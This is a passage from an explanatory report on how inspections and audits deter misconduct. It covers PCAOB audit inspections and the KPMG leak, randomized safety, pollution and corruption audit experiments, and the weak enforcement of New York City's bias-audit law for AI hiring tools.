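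An audit is supposed to give *reasonable assurance* that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. This is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, and auditing standards do not express it as a percentage. The 95% in the example applies to one test of one account, and only if the auditor would recognise a false invoice on seeing it.

### How the PCAOB selects audits

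The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. In 2024, 14 US firms were in the annual group. Six of them belong to global networks, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 143 firms and reviewed parts of 780 audits, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

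These tiers reflect how many companies a firm's bad work could affect, but not how likely its work is to be bad. Small US firms outside the global networks can go three years without an inspection, yet in 2025 inspectors found serious deficiencies in 32% of the audits they reviewed from these firms, compared with 8% of those from the Big Four.

Within each firm, inspectors select audits and then parts of each audit to review. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* states that inspectors generally use both risk-based and random selection, and that the firm cannot limit or influence their choices. Risk factors include the audited company's industry, its size and the results of earlier inspections. At annually inspected firms, inspectors choose roughly three quarters of their sample by risk and most of the rest at random. A special team picks about 5% of the sample to study new problems, such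 as how auditors assess a company's use of AI.

Inspectors mostly look at the parts of an audit that involve difficult judgements, such as when to count a sale as revenue. They also check some routine areas that they have seldom reviewed before, and vary these from year to year. In 2024 they found a deficiency in 10% of those areas, down from 15% the year before, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). They occasionally select an audit from an earlier year so that firms can't assume only the latest one matters.

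### What a Part I.A deficiency means

Inspectors read the audit team's files and interview its members. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm. If they are still concerned, they send a written comment, and the firm can reply. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report, which lists audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. For example, the team may have accepted a report from the company's computer system without testing whether the data in it were complete.

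A Part I.A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors often can't tell whether they are, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but have no direct access to the company's books or managers. The audit firm usually has to do more work to find out. That work sometimes confirms the original opinion and sometimes uncovers a material misstatement that leads the company to restate its accounts. The finding matters even if the accounts are right, because an auditor who skips a test may miss a misstatement in a later year.

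The PCAOB also warns that its inspections are not designed to find every deficiency, even in the audits it reviews. An audit with no findings may still have deficiencies in the parts inspectors did not examine.

### Why the deficiency rate doesn't measure average quality

The deficiency rate is the PCAOB's hit rate for Part I.A findings. Because inspectors choose most audits by risk, it should normally be higher than the rate among all audits. How much higher depends on how well they can identify risky ones, and the PCAOB has published figures that help to show this:

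| Year of inspection | Part I.A rate, random selection | Part I.A rate, risk-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39% | 40% |
| 2024 | 19% | 37% |

In 2024, audits selected for risk were about twice as likely as randomly selected audits to be found to have a serious deficiency. In 2023, the two rates were almost the same. Probably fewer than 100 audits a year are selected at random, so chance alone could shift their deficiency rate by around ten percentage points. Both 2024 rates are below the 39% that the PCAOB reported for all inspected firms that year, so they probably leave out many audits by smaller firms.

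A change in how inspectors select audits can also change the deficiency rate, even if audit quality stays the same. At the 2024 rates, a sample with 78% risk-based selections would have a combined deficiency rate of 33%, while a sample with 60% would have a rate of 30%. The PCAOB could avoid this problem by publishing the random results separately for each type of firm and pooling them over several years.

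Comparisons between firms are also unreliable. In 2025 inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four and found Part I.A deficiencies in three of Deloitte's and eight of KPMG's. Even if all the audits had been selected at random, the 95% confidence intervals for the deficiency rate would be about 1% to 13% for Deloitte and 6% to 23% for KPMG. The intervals overlap too much to conclude from one year's results that Deloitte's audits are better.

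### Evidence that inspection improves audits

The best evidence comes from outside the United States. Foreign companies that list their shares there must use an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but for years China and several European countries did not let the PCAOB's inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated earnings.

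This is evidence of general deterrence because it compares auditors who could be inspected with auditors who could not. The comparison is fairer than one between firms that inspectors chose and firms they passed over, because a government's decision to refuse access had little to do with the quality of any one auditor. But the countries differed in other ways, and more warnings do not always mean better audits, since an auditor who fears inspectors may warn too often. China began allowing inspections in 2022, so researchers can now test the result on auditors who could not be inspected before.

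Clients and investors also seem to value inspection. *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that foreign auditors gained 4% to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published reports on them. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used differences in when the new regime reached US companies, which depended on their auditor and the end of their financial year. It found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once a company's auditor came under public oversight. This suggests that investors trusted the numbers more, but it does not show that the numbers were more accurate.

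Some of the improvement may have come from weak auditors leaving the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 law, and that those firms had tended to do worse work than the ones that stayed. The law also changed many other things, so the improvement can't all be attributed to inspection. These studies compare some oversight with none, so they are little help to a regulator deciding whether to review 60 or 120 audits at a firm.

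### The KPMG leak

Inspection deters bad work only if a firm can't tell which audits inspectors will examine. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who had worked on inspections of the firm. KPMG needed better inspection results because inspectors had found serious deficiencies in more than half of the KPMG audits they reviewed in 2014. The recruit brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection. Two former colleagues at the PCAOB later passed on more lists, one shortly before joining KPMG and the other while hoping for a job there.

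In 2016, senior KPMG partners used a leaked list of audits selected for inspection to have staff review those audits again and improve the files before inspectors arrived. In early 2017, a partner who had learned that inspectors would review her audit reported the leak. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over staff cheating on internal training exams.

A leaked list of the audits chosen for inspection does more damage than advance notice of a visit to one factory. If a firm has 1,000 listed clients and knows which 50 audits inspectors will review, it can fix those 50 for a twentieth of the cost of improving all its work. Its deficiency rate would fall, although the other 950 audits would be no better. A regulator that took the lower rate as a sign of improvement might then inspect the firm less.

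The case also shows that auditors can alter inspectors' evidence after the work is finished. Auditors used to have up to 45 days after signing a report to assemble the final file, which gave KPMG time to revise work on audits that it knew inspectors had selected. The PCAOB is phasing in a 14-day limit, partly to make improper changes harder. It could also draw the random part of its sample only after the files are closed, so that no list could leak while firms can still alter the files. A firm could still predict the risk-based selections if it hired someone who knew the criteria, as KPMG did.

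### The fall in deficiency rates

The combined share of inspected Big Four audits with Part I.A deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The counts by firm come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
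|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% (9 of 63) | 5% (3 of 64) |
| EY | 37% | 28% (18 of 64) | 5% (3 of 64) |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% (13 of 64) | 13% (8 of 64) |
| PwC | 18% | 16% (10 of 64) | 9% (6 of 64) |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |

In September 2026, George Kramer, who had worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, published *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), which questioned the last drop in the firms' deficiency rate. He put the odds that chance explains the drop at about 1 in 14,000. He calculated that the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if earlier trends had continued.

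Kramer suspected that the PCAOB had become more lenient. Under the Trump administration, the SEC had replaced all but one member of its board, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Ellis (2026) also described the PCAOB as being under deregulatory pressure. The dates of the four inspection reports were spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer thought this might mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings from the drafts, which firms have 30 days to challenge. He acknowledged that he was speculating, because the law keeps those exchanges secret.

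Several facts suggest that audits did improve. Inspectors did most of the fieldwork for the 2025 inspections between April and August, on audits that the firms had generally completed by early 2025. In September 2025, the PCAOB's acting chair reported that preliminary results were better than the year before and credited the firms' efforts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). This was before the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, though it has an obvious interest in that explanation.

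The previous board had also put heavy pressure on firms, imposing $83 million in penalties between 2022 and 2025. That was 76% of all the penalties in auditing cases in the PCAOB's history, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The rate had been low before, too. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the Big Four rate at 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022.

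Results for other firms are mixed. The rate for annually inspected US firms outside the global networks fell from 52% to 18%, a larger drop in percentage points than the Big Four's. Those firms have less political influence, so favours to the largest firms would not explain the drop, but a general relaxation of standards could. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which suggests that the PCAOB had not stopped finding deficiencies everywhere. Audit regulators around the world found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. If new technology had transformed auditing, one might expect some of the benefit to appear abroad too.

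The Big Four's audits probably improved, but the published rate can't show by how much. Suppose 25% of the audits selected in 2024 had serious deficiencies and inspections caught 80% of those audits, so the published rate was 20%. The rate would fall to 8% if the true share of deficient audits fell to 10%. It would also fall to 8% if audits stayed the same and the PCAOB detected and reported only 32% of the deficient ones. Logothetis said in October 2026 that the PCAOB was still trying to identify the causes.

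Outsiders would need some evidence that is outside the control of the regulator's leadership. A second team, answerable to someone other than the PCAOB's board, could re-inspect a random sample of the audits with no findings. The PCAOB could also publish how many Part I.A findings it removed between the draft and final reports, without naming companies, but that might require a change in the law. Restatements provide a partial check, though they are rare and can take years to appear.

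### A shift towards quality-control systems

The PCAOB plans to move from judging firms mainly by individual audits to examining the systems they use to keep all their audits up to standard. These systems cover matters such as training, supervision, partners' pay and the choice of clients. In a June 2026 PCAOB speech, *Supplemental Request for Comment*, Logothetis argued that a deficient audit often results from a wider failure, such as too few staff. He hopes to pilot the new inspections in 2027 and introduce them fully in 2028.

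Inspectors can check an audit firm's quality control system as well as its individual audits, much as food inspectors check a dairy's heating records as well as its milk. One weakness in a firm's training can affect hundreds of audits, and inspectors who review the training could find it even if none of those audits were in their sample. But staff can ignore good written procedures under pressure, so inspectors still need to examine finished audits. The PCAOB intends to keep reviewing individual audits to validate its findings about the system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*.

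The PCAOB has not decided how many audits it will review. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported Logothetis as saying that the number could rise. PCAOB staff have since circulated slides suggesting 10 to 25 audits at each lower-risk firm in the annual group and 25 to 60 at each higher-risk one, but the board has not adopted them. Inspectors would add other audits chosen by risk or to test particular controls. If the base set of audits were a random sample, finding no deficiencies in 10 audits would still be consistent with a deficiency rate of up to 26%, and finding none in 25 with a rate of up to 11%. Samples that small could help inspectors assess a firm's system, but on their own they would provide little evidence about its audits.

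Under the proposal in the slides, a firm's past inspection results would also help decide its risk level, and inspectors would rely partly on a lower-risk firm's own tests of its controls. This would reward a good record, as in Harrington's model. But if the low rates of 2025 reflect lenient inspection, the firms that benefited would also face less scrutiny in future.

Less information may also become public. By law, the PCAOB keeps criticisms of a firm's quality-control system confidential if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, and in 2024 the board was fully satisfied in about 66% of the cases it decided. But if inspections produce more findings about systems and fewer about individual audits, a larger share of what inspectors learn will start out confidential. The proposal in the slides would also replace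 Part I.A with a new severity scale, whose top category covers audit failures and firms that may not be independent of their clients. The new categories may be clearer, but unless the PCAOB also reports results on the old basis for a few years, nobody will be able to tell whether the fall to 8% lasted.

The quality-control standard behind these plans, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). The board voted in September to ease some of its requirements (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). Its June proposal included dropping a rule that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Logothetis described the changes as narrow and said they would reduce unnecessary costs. Without the outside expert, however,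 the PCAOB would have one less independent check on the firms' own evaluations, which it is preparing to rely on more.

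## Field experiments on workplaces, polluting factories and local governments

Much of the evidence on inspection comes from comparing units that inspectors chose with units they did not choose, and the two groups usually differ before any inspection. Suppose a factory that normally has four injuries a year has eight through bad luck, and the increase prompts an inspection. The next year it has four again, so the inspection seems to have halved injuries even if it did nothing. The bias can also run the other way if inspectors go mostly to the dirtiest plants, because a simple comparison could then suggest that inspections cause pollution.

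When inspections are assigned at random, the inspected and uninspected groups should be alike on average at the start, so a clear difference later is probably due to the inspections. This reasoning underlies the random tax audits in the United States and Denmark, and researchers have also applied it to workplace safety, industrial pollution and public spending.

### Random safety inspections in California

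The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, is responsible for about 8 million workplaces. Even with help from state agencies, it can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). In California, inspectors chose some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one. The researchers compared how the two groups changed over time, so a constant difference between a workplace and its match would not distort the result, according to the US Department of Labor's review of the study.

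Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. Costs fell more than injuries, so the average injury must have cost about 19% less. Inspections may have been especially good at preventing serious accidents, but a few very expensive claims can change total costs a lot, so the 26% figure is probably less reliable than the 9%. Levine also said that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, which is a large extrapolation from 409 workplaces.

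The study's main limitation is that it measures only specific deterrence. The control workplaces could also have been inspected, and if that possibility made them safer, the comparison leaves out the benefit. An inspection can also prevent injuries without deterring anyone, for example by alerting a manager to an unguarded machine.

### Predicting where an inspection will prevent most injuries

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later examined which workplaces OSHA should inspect, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. They used the agency's Site-Specific Targeting programme, which sent inspectors to the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, typically those with two to four times the average US injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. OSHA allocated some of these inspections at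 random. The researchers found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%, which implies that a workplace would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that time.

The researchers then used machine learning to compare two ways of choosing workplaces: inspecting where the model predicts the most injuries, and inspecting where it predicts an inspection would prevent the most. These methods can select different workplaces. If a warehouse is expected to have 40 injuries and an inspection would prevent 5% of them, the visit would prevent two. If an inspection would prevent 20% of the 20 injuries expected at a foundry, it would prevent four, so the second method would select the foundry.

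Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have done nearly as well. This second rule is simpler to apply because an agency can predict injuries from ordinary records, but measuring how many injuries an inspection prevents requires random inspections or something close to them. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, argues that other agencies with small budgets could benefit from the same approach.

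These gains come from applying the models to past data, in which employers had no chance to react to the new rule by reporting fewer injuries. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a post by a University of Pennsylvania researcher for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, makes a related criticism of OSHA's existing targeting. It says OSHA's enforcement data show that selecting on injury rates alone leads to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that turn out to be fully compliant. The same rule misses firms that under-report injuries and firms whose dangerous conditions have not yet hurt anyone. The Site-Specific Targeting data can't show how many such firms there are, because the programme looked for workplaces with high injury rates.

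### Who pays the pollution auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants and relies partly on private auditors, much as stock market regulators rely on accounting firms. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and sends the regulator a report. As safeguards, the rules limit each audit team to 15 plants a year, bar audit firms from keeping the same client for more than three years in a row, and allow the regulator to decertify auditors who file false reports.

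Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (then roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

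The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half of the plants to the new system at random, and it changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
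- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The study calls these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from a plant's boiler, but back-checks found that 59% were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, which might explain some of the difference. But real emissions would be unlikely to fall just below the limit at so many plants.

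Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the way the firms were chosen, paid and checked, rather than from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. But the improvement was incomplete, since 39% of auditors' particulate readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

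### How the polluters responded

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the control group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. They give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' records of earlier violations.

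The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It changed so little because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above the limit. This pattern fits how the regulator punishes plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when they found more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore made little difference to the punishment a mildly polluting plant could expect, but they exposed the worst plants to a serious risk of closure.

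The experiment's main limit is that it made the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus for accuracy had an effect, because reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the season when the bonus began. The researchers think that higher pay alone would have achieved little, since auditors could have kept the money or handed part of it back to their clients. Back-checks alone would not have removed the incentive to please a client who might hire the auditor again.

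The back-checks covered only a fifth of readings, but an auditor makes many visits. An auditor with five clients makes 15 visits a year, and if each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that none would be checked is 3.5%. A regulator that samples auditors' work can therefore put every auditor at high risk of a check while revisiting only a small share of plants.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. They call these figures tentative, because the value of lower pollution is uncertain and the costs omit part of what plants spent on cleaning up. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people doing the back-checks could eventually start colluding with auditors.

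### Doubling inspections of polluting plants

The same researchers ran a second, concurrent experiment in Gujarat on the regulator's own inspections. They took 960 plants, including those in the audit experiment, and randomly assigned half to receive about twice as many inspections as before, so the regulator could not choose where the additional visits went.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that plants with extra inspections increased their compliance only slightly. According to its supplement, the increase was only weakly significant at the legal limit, and there was no significant effect on the share of readings below various multiples of the limit. Any improvement was therefore probably among plants close to compliance, whereas the audit reform had its largest effect on the dirtiest plants.

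The evidence suggests that officials did not ignore the reports from the extra visits. The officials who decided what to do about a plant were not told whether an inspection was part of the experiment, and they responded to similar findings in similar ways. However, they didn't respond very often. In the control group, they left the plant alone at 83% of the points at which they could have taken action.

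When the regulator did act, the process could be slow. In one case, inspectors visited a plant in September 2008 and officials ordered it to close in January 2009. The plant installed new equipment, but officials evidently found this inadequate and ordered it to close again in May. It then changed its production process and received permission to reopen in late June, more than nine months after the first visit.

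Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections achieved so little mainly because they were assigned at random rather than aimed at the worst polluters. Inspectors found more extreme violators at plants they chose themselves than at plants chosen at random. The regulator normally visited half of all plants less than once a year, but could visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

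That threefold advantage comes from a simulation, since the experiment did not compare plants given only random inspections with plants given only discretionary ones. The model also assumes that the regulator chooses plants to reduce pollution as much as possible. If inspectors sometimes avoid a plant because its owner has political friends, or return to one because it pays bribes, the advantage of discretion is smaller than the model estimates.

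Shortly before the final survey, the researchers also had letters sent to some plants reminding them of their legal emission limits. The letters had no significant effect. The Danish tax letters described earlier did change behaviour, but they stated a high probability of an audit, whereas the reminders gave plants no new information about their chance of being caught. The Gujarat plants also had little time to respond before the survey.

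### Audits of Indonesian village roads

Corruption is hard to study because the people involved hide it. To measure it, Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, had engineers independently estimate what more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia should have cost. He measured missing money as the difference between each estimate and the village's official accounts.

The government normally audited 4% of such projects. Villages in the audit group learned in advance that the probability had risen to 100%, and their missing spending fell by about eight percentage points. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, this reduction was more than enough to justify the cost of the audits. Because the announcement came first, the experiment tested how people respond to the threat of an audit, whereas the workplace studies tested the effects of past visits.

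The increase in the audit probability was also very large. If an audit always catches theft, then by Becker's test the increase cut the penalty needed for deterrence from over 25 times the gain to just over the gain itself. If the response were proportional, raising the probability from 4% to 14% would reduce missing spending by less than one percentage point. The real response might be larger or smaller, because the experiment compared only the two extremes.

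Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. Greater participation reduced missing wages but had little average effect on total missing money. One likely reason is that workers know whether they have been paid, while it takes an engineer to tell how much stone went into a finished road.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government has used a lottery to decide which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by a network of researchers who run randomised evaluations, reports a sample of 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013. These municipalities had 2,241 audits, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, so at least 292 audits were repeat visits. Auditors can measure corruption only in the places they visit, so researchers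 need repeat visits to see what an earlier audit changed, by comparing municipalities drawn for a second time with those drawn for the first time.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of legal action by 20%. The 8% is a proportional reduction, so it is not comparable with the eight percentage points in Indonesia. If auditors found 50 irregularities in a municipality, an 8% reduction would leave 46.

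An audit could reduce corruption by making politicians afraid of losing the next election or of other consequences, such as prosecution. To separate these effects, Avis and colleagues fitted a model of politicians' behaviour to the data and estimated that most of the reduction came from consequences other than losing votes. This conclusion depends more on modelling assumptions than the 8% estimate does, though the increase in legal action makes it plausible.

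Audits are an imperfect way to measure the effect of earlier audits, because a mayor who has been through one may have learned to hide theft better, which would make corruption appear to fall. If Brazilian mayors did so, the true reduction in corruption is smaller than 8%. Olken's engineers, by contrast, estimated costs from the roads themselves.

### Differences in effect size and penalties

The table brings together the results, which use different measures of harm and so don't give a ranking.

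| Study | What chance decided | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Which Californian workplaces had a safety inspection | 409 inspected workplaces and 409 matched ones | 9% fewer injuries |
| Johnson and colleagues | Which high-injury US workplaces had an inspection | Workplaces in OSHA's targeting programme | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |
| Duflo and colleagues, audit reform | Which plants came under the new audit system | 473 plants | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance, and less pollution |
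| Duflo and colleagues, extra inspections | Which plants had more inspections | 960 plants | Slightly higher compliance |
| Olken | Which villages expected a certain audit | More than 600 road projects | Missing spending down by eight percentage points |
| Avis and colleagues | Which municipalities had an audit | 1,949 municipalities | 8% less corruption after an earlier audit |

A single inspection or audit typically led to a modest improvement of 8% or 9%. The largest change came from the audit reform in Gujarat, which changed the auditors' incentives and subjected them to checks for two years. It was also the only one of the six that addressed a conflict of interest, and most inspectorates start from a less corrupt system than Gujarat's.

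The experiments provide much less evidence on units that were not inspected, since the control groups usually faced some threat of inspection too. The Gujarat audit study offers a little tentative evidence. Late in the experiment, the researchers began back-checking plants under the old system as well. Audit firms that had recently had one of these checks reported more accurately at plants under that system, apparently because they realised that any plant could now be checked.

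Penalties help explain where inspection worked. In Brazil, the threat of legal action seems to have mattered more than pressure from voters. In Gujarat, plants responded mainly where the regulator was likely to close them. Random inspections there mostly found mild violations, for which the regulator rarely did more than write a letter or issue a citation. The same inspections might have achieved more if the regulator had fined every plant in proportion to its excess pollution.

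### When random selection beats an inspector's judgement

In the two Gujarat experiments, random assignment made auditors far more honest, but random inspections did less good than those the regulator chose for itself. The results differ because random assignment took the choice of auditor away from plants, which wanted auditors who would find nothing, while random inspection replaced the choices of a regulator that had useful, if imperfect, information about where the worst pollution was.

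The value of an inspector's judgement therefore depends on how good that information is and how much of it the inspector has already used. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator's usual visits already reach 40 of them. A hundred extra visits at random would reach, on average, one of the other ten. Without any earlier inspections, the same hundred visits would reach an average of five extreme polluters. Random inspections look weakest when an agency adds them to well-targeted ones, as happened in Gujarat.

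But the regulator's targeting was far from ideal. Duflo and colleagues concluded that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues concluded that better predictions could have made the same number of OSHA inspections up to twice as effective. So discretion can be better than a lottery and still be far from the best option, particularly if the regulator has unused data.

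OSHA chose randomly among workplaces that already had high injury rates, so it combined risk-based and random selection. The workplace studies therefore do not show that purely random selection is the best way to prevent injuries. If the agency had drawn from all 8 million workplaces, most inspections would have gone to places with few injuries to prevent, and the average inspection would almost certainly have prevented fewer than 2.4 injuries.

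Random selection is more valuable when the aim is to limit favouritism or collect data. A lottery makes it harder for a government to send auditors only to its opponents, and a mayor can't lobby to be left out of the draw. Random selection also produces data for better targeting, as the IRS's random audits do. Johnson and colleagues could estimate where inspections prevent the most injuries because OSHA had chosen some inspections at random.

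## Checks on AI products in New York City and the European Union

Two laws give public authorities more AI systems to oversee than they can examine. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants, and the European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of products. Under both laws, companies arrange most of the checks, and the authorities decide which companies' checks to review. Neither the city nor the EU's national authorities have a complete list of the systems in use, so they can't easily draw a random sample or work out how many companies are breaking the rules.

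### The yearly bias audit

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

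The law covers a tool only if its score, ranking or other simple output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives the score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit, but an employer that uses the same software and gives the score 30% and an interview 40% does not.

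The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group to get the *impact ratio*. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 52.2% of white men and 42.0% of Black men, so the ratio for Black men is 0.81. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It lets an employer keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if the employer publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply.

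Some of these ratios are very noisy. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and one group contains only four men, three of whom score above the median. If one of those three had scored below it, the group's ratio would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.67.

The law bars anyone who helped build the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, from auditing it. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors before the experiment there, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's calculations.

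### Complaint-led enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She said it had received few complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

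A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. When an employer breaks the notice rule, applicants don't know there is a tool to complain about. Even applicants who know about the tool see only their own rejection, so they can't tell how it treats different groups. Employers that give proper notice may therefore attract more complaints than those that hide their tools.

Complaining was also difficult. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city told one test caller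 to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department had not tried to find out why it received so few complaints.

### How much the city's reviews missed

The department reviewed 32 companies whose bias audits Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified in their publications, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and where employers had posted the results.

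This is a rare measurement of an inspectorate's sensitivity. A second team could provide the same kind of measurement for the FDA's one-day visits or the PCAOB's reviews. If all 17 problems were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them. If only five were real, it caught 20%. The comptroller's staff may also have missed some problems, in which case the department's sensitivity was lower still. These figures count problems, so they don't show how many of the 32 companies were in violation.

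The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But if it has a 6% chance of noticing a violation at each company, it would have about a 14% chance of finding none at 32 companies even if all of them were breaking the law.

Misrouted calls and weak reviews compound each other. If 1,000 applicants with justified complaints called the hotline, 250 would reach the department at the measured rate. If the department investigated those complaints as poorly as it reviewed the 32 companies, it would confirm about 15 of them.

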